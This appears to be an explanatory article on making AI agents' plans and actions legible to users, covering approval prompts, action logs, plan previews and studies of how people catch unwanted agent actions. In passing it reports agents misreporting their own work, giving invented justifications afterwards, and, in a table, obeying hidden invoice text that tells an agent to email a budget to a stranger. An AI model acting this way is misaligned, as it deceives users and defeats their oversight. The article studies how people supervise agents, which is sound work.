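# Making AI agents' plans and actions legible to their users

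## What an agent does and what its user can see of it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it judges the task done. Computer-use agents work through screens by clicking, typing and scrolling. Coding agents read and edit source code and run commands. A single request can lead to a long series of actions, many of which change something that belongs to the user or other people, such as a file, a shopping cart or a colleague's inbox.

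Legibility is the user's ability to tell, in time and without too much effort, what the agent intends to do, is doing and has done. Designers try to provide it with a few interface techniques. A plan preview lists the intended steps before the agent starts. An approval prompt pauses the run until the user allows or refuses one action. An action log shows the user a record of the steps. A diff shows what an edit added, removed or changed. A checkpoint is a saved state that the work can return to.

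### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. When the user makes a request, the harness, the ordinary software around the model, adds it to the end of a prompt that already contains general instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the working folder. In Codex, the prompt also includes a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command. So part of what the user sees depends on settings that were in place before the request.

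One of Codex's tools updates a task plan, which is text that the model writes and can rewrite midway through the task. Each action comes from a new query to the model, with the plan as one part of the input, rather than automatically from the plan.

The model then outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, meaning one action with its arguments, such as a command to run in a given folder. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the harness does. Before execution, the software can hold the action back, show it to the user and wait.

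After the harness executes the call, it appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message without another call, which ends the turn. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The main product is often the code that the agent has written to the disk, which a user who reads only the final message does not see.

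The diagram in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a rival coding agent, shows the same cycle in three phases (gather context, take action, verify results) and includes a note that the user can interrupt at any point. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets the user inspect the agent's work and intervene at more points. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before anything runs. During the run, the window shows each action in text beside a live browser. The user can pause the agent, write a correction or take over the browser, and the agent needs approval for high-stakes actions. At the end, the user can review the actions behind the answer or ask follow-up questions.

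### Twelve actions, two of them unwanted

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the shared project folder, enter the September invoices in the budget spreadsheet, and email the team a summary. The agent makes twelve tool calls.

| No. | Action | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List the contents of the shared folder | Nothing |
| 2 | List the file names in "Site photos" and "Site photos (2)" | Nothing |
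| 3 | Create a folder named "Archive" | One new folder |
| 4 | Move 31 old drafts into "Archive" | The location of 31 files |
| 5 | Delete "Site photos (2)" | The folder disappears for everyone who shares it |
| 6 | Rename four files to a common pattern | Four file names |
| 7 | Open the budget spreadsheet | Nothing |
| 8 | Read the September invoices | Nothing |
| 9 | Enter the invoice amounts in the spreadsheet | Six cells |
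| 10 | Open a file named "Team contacts" | Nothing |
| 11 | Write a draft of the summary | One new draft |
| 12 | Send the summary to every address in "Team contacts" | Nine people receive an email |

Actions 5 and 12 are unwanted actions, meaning the user would have refused or changed them had they understood them in time. The two photo folders hold files with the same names, but a colleague has drawn measurements on the pictures in the second folder. The contacts file is from last year, so it includes two people who now work for another company and omits the newest member of the team. The harness deletes the folder, sends the email and returns success both times, and the agent ends by telling the user that it has removed duplicates, updated the budget and sent the summary to the team.

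Both mistakes begin in steps that change nothing. At action 2 the agent compares file names without opening the files, and at action 10 it reads the contacts file regardless of its date. A user who looked only at the changes would see a deletion and an email, both ordinary for such a task, and would miss the evidence of the mistakes in the two harmless-looking reads.

### Delegation and supervision before language models

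The question of what users should see of delegated work is decades old. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate about it from two conferences on user interfaces. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which users select things by pointing, every action is quick, small and reversible, and the screen responds at once. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents that acted for users who were busy elsewhere. One agent could sell a second-hand CD by negotiating the price after the owner set an opening price of $12, a floor of $9 and a deadline of two months.

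Maes argued that people have to delegate at some point, because the web had become too large and changeable for anyone to survey on a screen and people had more tasks than they could attend to. She was willing to give up control over the details, as people do with a car mechanic, as long as the job was done more or less right. Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents obscured who was responsible for what software does, and he wanted designers to show users what was happening so that they could monitor and supervise it. Their positions ended up fairly close. On one slide, Maes named understanding and control as the two issues that an agent's interface has to settle, and Shneiderman remarked that he might have written that slide himself.

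Agents' mistakes can do more harm now than they could then. Maes deliberately picked tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting a web page that the user does not care for, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Deleting the wrong folder is more serious. Someone who deletes a folder by hand has at least looked at it in order to select it. When an agent does the deleting, the user no longer has to look, so another part of the interface has to give them a chance to do so.

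That is harder than it sounds. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why for process plants and flight decks. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a human operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Having the operator write a log does not solve this, because people can copy figures without taking them in. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

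Two of Bainbridge's recommendations apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, and work at a rate the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The second is that automatic systems should fail obviously. The agent in the example does not, because both unwanted actions return success. Her argument applies less well where it depends on time pressure, because an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot thinks, but an agent can usually wait an hour before running a delete command. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed.

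OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* brought the word legibility into the discussion of language-model agents. It lists "legibility of agent activity" as one of seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue that the more a user knows about an agent's actions and reasoning, the easier it is to notice trouble and step in, during the run or afterwards. They recommend keeping a ledger of the agent's actions, because it can cover more of them than approval prompts can without slowing the agent much. They also acknowledge that an agent may produce thousands of words of reasoning per action, more than a user can feasibly follow, and that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards will probably invent a reason.

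### What legibility includes and leaves out

The definition includes the words "in time" because finding out what an agent did is of no use to the user once it is too late to act. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The deadline varies with the action. If the shared drive keeps deleted files for thirty days, the user has thirty days to notice that the photos are gone, but the user has to notice wrong recipients before the agent sends the message.

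The effort of checking an agent's work matters because users can skip the check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that when communication with an agent is cumbersome, users either verify less or spend longer verifying than the task itself would have taken them. A complete record of every click can therefore be accurate but of little use. Legibility also depends on the user. A list of shell commands that a programmer understands at a glance may mean nothing to a bookkeeper.

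Explaining a model's internals is a separate task from showing what an agent did. A user can know that the agent deleted a folder without knowing anything about the computations that led it to do so. Shavit and colleagues do count reasoning as part of legibility, and they say deployers might one day show users the results of probing a model's internal representations, though they call such methods nascent. For the photo folder, the useful fact is much simpler, namely that the agent compared only the names. Some of the model's reasoning is also hidden from users. In Bolin's example of a step in Codex, the stored record holds a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

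An account can also be easy to follow but false. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of twelve people who used Magentic-UI, one participant was putting together a pizza order with garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. How reliable a record is depends largely on whether software wrote it while executing the actions or the model composed it as a report.

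Finally, control is the power to stop, change or reverse the work, and it is separate from legibility. A user who watches action 12 happen may be able to read every address but have no way to recall the email. Another may have a stop button on the screen through all twelve actions and never press it because each line looks fine. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put it, users must find and define a problem before they can take control to correct it. Stopping an agent can also cause problems, which Shavit and colleagues discuss separately as interruptibility. For example, if a user halts an agent after it has sent two of the invitations to a five-person meeting, those two people will expect a meeting that may not happen.

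### Before, during and after the action

A plan preview or an editable task list comes first, before the run. For the example request, it would probably include "remove duplicate folders" and "email the summary to the team", and most users would accept both. The agent chooses "Site photos (2)" only after action 2 and the contacts file only at action 10, so the plan could hardly name either.

Approval prompts also come before the action, but they appear mid-run, once the agent has the action's arguments ready. A prompt at action 5 could name the folder and the number of files in it, and one at action 12 could list the nine addresses. Previews of changes to a document or spreadsheet belong at the same point. Shavit and colleagues warn that users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and that they have less time to consider each action when they must approve many.

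While the agent is acting, the user can follow a live view and a growing action log, and can pause the agent or take over. These work only if somebody is watching, and eight of the twelve participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. Even an attentive user may be too slow to stop a deletion, which can finish in a fraction of a second. The live view then shows the mistake only after it has happened, but early notice still helps if it keeps the agent from building further steps on the mistake.

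Afterwards the user has the final report, the full log, diffs and undo. A diff of the spreadsheet would confirm that action 9 went well but would not show what happened to the photos. The user can return to a checkpoint only if the harness saved it before the action. A checkpoint of the shared folder from before action 5 would restore the photos, but no checkpoint on the user's side could remove the email from nine inboxes. Shavit and colleagues propose that actions the user can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval. By that rule, the agent could delete the folder without asking if the drive keeps deleted files for a while, but it would have to wait for approval before sending the email.

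## What counts as noticing an unwanted action

To measure how well an interface helps people catch unwanted actions, a researcher has to decide which actions are unwanted and what counts as catching one. Neither is obvious in the case of the deleted photo folder, because the user may well have read "Delete Site photos (2)" in the log and thought it was fine.

### Kinds of unwanted action

Unwanted actions come in roughly five kinds. The examples are things that did or could go wrong in the folder task.

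| Kind | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain error | The agent attempts the right thing and gets it wrong | It enters an invoice for 1,540 as 1,450 |
| Unstated assumption | The request leaves a gap and the agent fills it wrongly | It takes last year's contacts file for the current team |
| Action beyond the request | The agent does work that nobody asked for | It redesigns the budget spreadsheet |
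| Side effect | A wanted action has an unwanted consequence | Moving the drafts breaks links in a colleague's document |
| Deliberate harm | An attacker, or the agent itself, pursues a harmful goal | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to email the budget to a stranger, and it does |

The kinds overlap. Deleting the photos involved an error (the folders were not duplicates) and an assumption (that tidying includes deleting).

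Unwanted actions also differ in how users can detect them. A user can find a plain error by comparing the spreadsheet with the invoices. An action based on an unstated assumption is harder to spot because it looks like the one the user asked for. A list of changed files exposes work beyond the request, but it can miss side effects, such as a broken link in a document that isn't on the list. An attacker has a strong incentive to make a harmful action look routine.

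*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often the five kinds occur in coding. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected, and kept 16,118 episodes. Each episode could have several labels. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of episodes, written faulty code in 18% and gone beyond the request in 10%. The most common label, at 38%, was breaking an explicit instruction, which spans the five kinds. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, which matters here mainly because a false report can hide any of the other problems.

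### Hard cases for the definition

An action is unwanted if the user would have stopped or changed it had they known in time, even if they feel differently afterwards. Suppose the user learns that the summary went to two outsiders and says "never mind, good enough". The action was still unwanted if they would have removed the two addresses before the email went out, but not if they would have let it go anyway. Satisfaction with the result does not show that the user wanted the action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users often regret it when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result a success. The evidence comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science undergraduates who were new to delegating tasks to agents. Asking users afterwards is also an imperfect test, since some Magentic-UI users changed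 their standard of correctness along the way.

A user's goals can also change during a task. Developers often refine a request as they see what the agent produces, so it makes sense to judge each action by what the user wanted when the agent took it. If the user decides after action 4 that the old drafts should have stayed where they were, moving them was not unwanted. If the agent archives ten more drafts after the user has told it to stop, those moves are unwanted. If the user changes their mind without telling the agent, the next move is still unwanted because the definition depends on the user's wishes, though the agent is hardly to blame.

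Researchers disagree about whether wasted effort counts as an unwanted action. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls a computer-use agent's action aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful attempt can meet all three conditions. Mittal and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of agent failures from Reddit posts, do count waste as a failure. The most common category in their data, at 15% of reported failures, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Both views fit the definition used here, because few users would refuse one unnecessary click, but most would refuse the hundredth repetition of a step that keeps failing.

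The definition fits less well when no single action is at fault. If an agent stops halfway through a task, the fault is an omission, so the user had no action to refuse. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to harm, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) includes this case in its definition of unintended behaviour. Researchers then have to count the omission or the whole sequence as one fault, and they should settle this before they calculate a detection rate.

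### From display to correction

Correcting an unwanted action depends on four stages: the interface shows the information that would reveal it, the user notices that information, the user understands that the action is wrong, and the user acts in time. These stages follow *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight. In that framework, intervening requires both the ability to intervene and a feasible way to do it.

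The log line "Delete Site photos (2)" shows that an agent is deleting a photo folder, but not that it checked for duplicates by comparing only file names. A user who reads "compared by name only" and moves on has seen the warning without understanding that the photos themselves may differ.

Some invented numbers show how the losses add up. Suppose the interface shows 90% of unwanted actions adequately, users notice half of those, understand 80% of what they notice, and act in time on 90% of what they understand. The share they correct is

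0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32.

Users correct about a third of unwanted actions, although three of the four stages work well. Showing every unwanted action would raise that share only to 0.36, while raising the noticing rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.52. The stages also affect each other. If the extra detail from showing everything lowers the noticing rate to 0.4, the share corrected falls to 0.29.

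People fail to catch unwanted actions at different stages. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent's written plan and its live browser side by side. Eight of them described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. The interface had shown these actions, but participants were looking at the wrong panel. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether they could correct the ones they saw.

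In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks in which a coding agent sometimes introduced a silent defect, a fault that passes the checks the user is shown. Across 71 tasks with such a defect, participants produced evidence that could expose it in 35, recognised it in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more tasks by other routes. In five tasks, then, participants had the evidence but misread it. Counting only corrections would group these five with the tasks in which participants never had any evidence.

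### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A user who flags every action will catch every unwanted one, so the share of unwanted actions caught means little on its own. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, calls this share the hit rate and pairs it with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the user flags.

The theory assumes that every action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Acceptable actions produce a bell curve of suspicion, and unwanted ones produce another bell curve further up the scale. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds their threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for the basic model with equally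 wide curves. Researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell the two groups apart.

In an invented case, a reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 200 actions, two of them unwanted. The reviewer's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5, which is good discrimination. But on average they correctly flag 1.6 unwanted actions and wrongly flag 9.9 of the 198 acceptable ones. Only 1.6 of 11.5 flags, about 14%, are correct, because acceptable actions far outnumber unwanted ones.

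A second reviewer with the same d′ might want more evidence before objecting.

| Reviewer (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects readily | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 14% |
| Objects reluctantly | 46% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 48% |

The reluctant reviewer wastes far less time but misses more than half of the unwanted actions. Which reviewer is better depends on how common unwanted actions are and how serious each kind of mistake is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Risking an unnecessary pause may not be worthwhile before renaming a file, but it probably is before emailing outsiders. Overall accuracy obscures these tradeoffs, since a user who approves everything judges about 99% of the 200 actions correctly, while the reviewer who objects readily judges only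 about 95% correctly.

One session isn't enough to estimate these rates. With two unwanted actions, the hit rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. A common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With N = 2, a user who caught neither action gets a hit rate of 25% and one who caught both gets 75%, so a usable estimate needs many more unwanted actions.

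### Why people miss rare faults

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

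The cause seems to be mostly a higher threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably, so they moved from the first row of the table towards the second. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and because fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

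How far this carries over to agents is an open question. The experiments used letters, shapes, objects, X-rays and luggage, and the searchers knew what they were looking for, which someone supervising an agent often does not. The shift was also larger when the experimenter told people after every trial whether they had been right, so Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in many real settings. Nobody marks a user's approvals that way, but an agent reports success after nearly every action, including the bad ones, and users may well take that as confirmation that they were right to approve.

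The effect is also hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, only one of which raised detection. That one mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. These results give little reason to expect that adding fake unwanted actions to a user's approval prompts would help much.

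### Confidence, time and clicks

Detection is hard to measure because someone has to know which actions were unwanted. Confidence, time and activity are easier to record but are poor substitutes. Confidence is the clearest example, since the developers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often highly confident about code whose defects they had missed.

Time spent on a task looks like a better indicator of noticing. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. But some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so it may be as much a result of detection as a cause. Time on task also doesn't show whether a user was reading or away from the screen.

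Clicks and keystrokes are even weaker evidence that a user noticed an unwanted action. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, yet they fixed only 28 of the defects. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and participants spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded. Eye tracking gave no reliable marker either. A click on "Allow" is weaker evidence than any of these, because users can approve an action without reading it.

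Users' memories are also incomplete. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind in question. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Participants also rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. This is worrying if true, but they were rating written scenarios, and the researchers didn't measure whether they would have noticed the failures.

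### What planted faults can and cannot measure

The usual solution is to plant the faults, so that researchers know how many there are, can count the misses, and can show the same faults to people using different interfaces. Planting also yields enough cases to study. Ning and colleagues inserted deviations into normal runs of computer-use agents because harmful ones occur too sporadically to collect in bulk. In their benchmark, 1,000 of 2,264 actions are misaligned. This mix is useful for testing automatic detectors, but it doesn't measure how often agents go wrong.

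Unusually frequent faults are also a problem in experiments with people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the agent's first attempt was defective in four of every six tasks. If people need stronger evidence before they object when faults are rare, those who meet a fault once in several hundred actions will probably catch a smaller share than the laboratory figure suggests. Participants may also guess what the study is about. One of them, after learning that a solution had failed, suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. Other influences lower the laboratory figure. Another participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and someone whose own photos are at stake may look harder.

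The choice of faults matters at least as much. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers wrote. A comparison between two interfaces tested on the same faults is more trustworthy than either detection rate alone, though a different set of faults could still change the result.

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, but they can't show how many unwanted actions users missed. Tang and colleagues could find only the episodes in which a developer objected in the conversation. If a developer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the fault, the log looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

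## Plan previews and editable task lists

Many interfaces show the user an editable plan before the agent starts, and some keep it on screen as a task list while the agent works.

The same list can be a forecast, a binding constraint or a record of progress, and how well it protects the user depends on which it is. A forecast describes what the agent will probably do, but the agent can still do something else. A binding constraint limits what the harness will execute. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant with such a limit. Each top-level step of the plan became exactly one action, so the agent could not take more actions than the plan had steps. A record of progress shows how much of the work is done. The task plan in Codex is mostly a record of progress, since the model can rewrite it midway through a task.

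Some coding agents restrict their own actions until the user approves a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent can read files but not edit them before approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. After approval, the plan is text in the model's prompt, and the permission settings determine what the agent may do, so approving a plan to "update the login page" does not limit the agent to that page.

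### From plan to action

In Magentic-UI, a lead agent asks a question if the user's request seems unclear. It then writes a plan, sometimes after a web search or with help from a plan the user saved earlier. Each step has a title, a line of details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. They chose ordinary sentences for the plans over a more flexible format, such as a small Python program, because users can read and edit sentences.

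The user can edit the steps directly, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The lead agent then revises the plan, and this repeats until the user accepts it. During the run, the lead agent repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works, then instructs a sub-agent. The sub-agent that operates the browser can take several actions per instruction, so a two-step plan may involve many clicks. If the plan no longer works, the lead agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

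Planning together is meant to clear up misunderstandings before the agent starts a run, which can take from a few minutes to several hours. It also lets users contribute what they know. For example, an agent asked to find a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon. If the user believes that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, they can correct that step in a few seconds.

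Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of human input with a simulated user, a second language model that commented on plans and helped when asked. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of 162 test questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. Only part of this large gain comes from planning, because the simulated user also helped during the run and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agent had none. A model that reads every line of a plan probably also helps more than a person would. The test measured correct answers and did not track unwanted actions.

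### Ways to edit a plan

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets researchers switch between planning and execution. The user highlights a question in a project document and picks one of several plans the agent proposes. The user can edit the plan like a bulleted list, and a switch beside each step assigns it to the user or the agent. The user can run one step at a time and correct its output before continuing, or let the agent run until it reaches a step assigned to the user. If an edit makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. For instance, if the user changes "find papers" to "find prominent authors", a following step that looks for similar papers has no papers to start from.

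*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents, and arrows show which later subtasks use its results. The user can edit the graph by hand, write feedback about the whole plan or a selected part, or have the model merge or split boxes.

These systems offer six main operations between them. The examples apply each one to the folder task.

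| Operation | Example | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite a step | Change "email the team" to "save a draft for me" | Later steps may no longer fit |
| Add a step | "Show me any folder before deleting it" | The agent has to apply it at the right moment |
| Split a step | Turn "tidy the folder" into "archive old drafts" and "remove duplicates" | The user has to see that the step hides two jobs |
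| Comment on a selected part | Select the tidying steps and write "move files only" | The revised part may not fit the rest |
| Revise the whole plan | "Do the invoices first, then ask me about the folder" | Steps the user liked may change |
| Reassign a step | The user decides which folders are duplicates | The run waits for the user |

In a test of language models, commenting on a selected part of a plan worked worse than asking for a new plan. He, Kim and colleagues damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, then gave a model instructions for each repair. They also ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems, and 84% gave the right answer when the model had rewritten the whole plan, compared with 55% when it had rewritten only the selected part. The gap was widest when the repair merged parallel steps (76% against 2%) or added a new step (86% against 13%). The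 model probably struggled because it saw only the selected part and its inputs and outputs, since giving it the full plan raised the average to 66%.

When the model rewrote everything, however, it also changed between 0% and 2.7% of the steps outside the intended repair, depending on the kind of repair. It changed none of them when it worked on a selection. Even a few such changes could go unnoticed, because a user who has already checked those steps has little reason to read them again.

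### How people used these operations

He, Kim and colleagues also watched 13 people at an industry research lab repair plans for eight questions, such as how far apart the birthplaces of certain sports stars are. Each person used AMBIPOM for four questions and a simpler version, with only manual edits and comments on the whole plan, for the other four. AMBIPOM's extra operations reduced effort, and comments on a selected part reduced the number of exchanges, but participants produced slightly better plans with the simpler version. They saw comments on the whole plan as easy to make but risky, which one participant described as "rolling a dice". Manual edits were laborious but precise, and many people favoured automatic merging and splitting as a compromise.

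Ten of the 13 participants checked and cleaned the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. As the session went on, participants checked less and accepted more results that merely looked plausible. Tiredness may explain this, since the sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, but people who supervise agents at work get tired too. The sample was also small, and the participants were unusually experienced with language models.

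Cocoa did better on users' sense of control. Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, a statistically significant difference. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ reliably. With Cocoa, participants spent a third of the session passively reading output, compared with just over half with chat.

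The participating researchers ran 86 plan steps in Cocoa, made 28 edits to steps, added 12 steps and deleted 4. They accepted most steps as the agent wrote them, perhaps because the steps were good or because they did not check them closely. The plans contained no planted faults, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. The chat window used for comparison had no plan, so the results also cannot show which of Cocoa's features helped.

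How people reassigned steps depended on how much time they had. In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because the session was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and deciding a project's direction. One participant often kept the final step, which dealt with the project's new idea, because they did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

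Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people who ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Seven described or made edits to the plan before the run, usually to add a personal preference. Ten changed the plan during the run, with mixed success. One participant said they were lenient with plans because they did not yet clearly understand how the system worked. Five found the plans wordy or complained that a single step combined several ideas.

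### Plan-Then-Execute

None of these studies was large enough to show whether editing makes plans better or helps users know which plans to trust. He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited 347 people online and analysed data from 248 of them, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced mostly low-quality plans. Participants completed six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model already old when the study appeared. All actions were simulated.

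The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group took no part in planning or execution, one could edit the plan, one could intervene during execution, and one could do both. Those who edited plans could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who could intervene saw each proposed action and could let it proceed, ask for a different one or specify an action themselves. After seeing the result, they could also ask the agent to repeat the action.

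The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and all the necessary details. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

| Task | Original plan | After editing (two groups) | Correct results: no involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency transactions | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
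| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. It improved the currency plan but damaged all three correct ones, which had no room for improvement. Editing had a significant effect on results in only two tasks, helping with the currency transactions and hurting with the alarms. Taking part in execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where participants could reject an itinerary that did not match the request. Even then, fewer than a quarter of the results were correct.

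The currency plan best shows how a plan can look right but fail. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan had one top-level step for logging in and another for "foreign exchange transactions", which listed both transactions underneath. A reader who compared the plan with the request would find nothing missing. But the assistant turned each top-level step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had to split the second step to fix this. Although a tutorial had explained the rule, only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result.

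The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. Trust was calibrated about half the time in every group, so being able to edit plans did not improve calibration. Among the people who could not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never produced a correct result.

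The measure is less convincing for the credit card task. In the groups that could not edit the plan, 79% to 89% of participants trusted it, and the study counts all of them as wrong because the plan was imperfect. But the assistant got the task right 72% to 78% of the time in those groups, so trusting the plan was often sensible.

Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plans. Calibration did not improve, as it would have if people had lost confidence mainly in the flawed plans. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

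A better model would write better plans and probably not lose a transaction this way, so the specific error rates are out of date. But it would not obviously help people recognise the flaws that remain, and it would give them more correct plans to spoil by editing. The study also cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because the three flawed plans were for the three tasks that people saw as riskier.

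### Four premises

The argument that previews prevent unwanted actions depends on four premises:

1. The plan mentions the harmful step.
2. The user recognises it as harmful.
3. The agent takes in the user's edit.
4. The execution follows the edited plan.

In the folder task, the deletion isn't in the plan because the agent chooses "Site photos (2)" only after looking in the shared folder. This is a basic limit of planning first, since the agent discovers many of its actions along the way and users can't reject actions that aren't in the plan.

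An agent can get around this by exploring before it plans, as in Claude Code's plan mode. Five of the twelve actions in the example only read or list something. If the agent did those first, its plan could include "delete 'Site photos (2)', a duplicate of 'Site photos'". The user could then see the harmful step, but would have to know that the folders differ to recognize the harm. The step looks like exactly what they asked for, just as the currency plan did. The plan would be more useful if it included the evidence, such as "same file names, contents not compared". None of these studies tested whether such a note makes people check.

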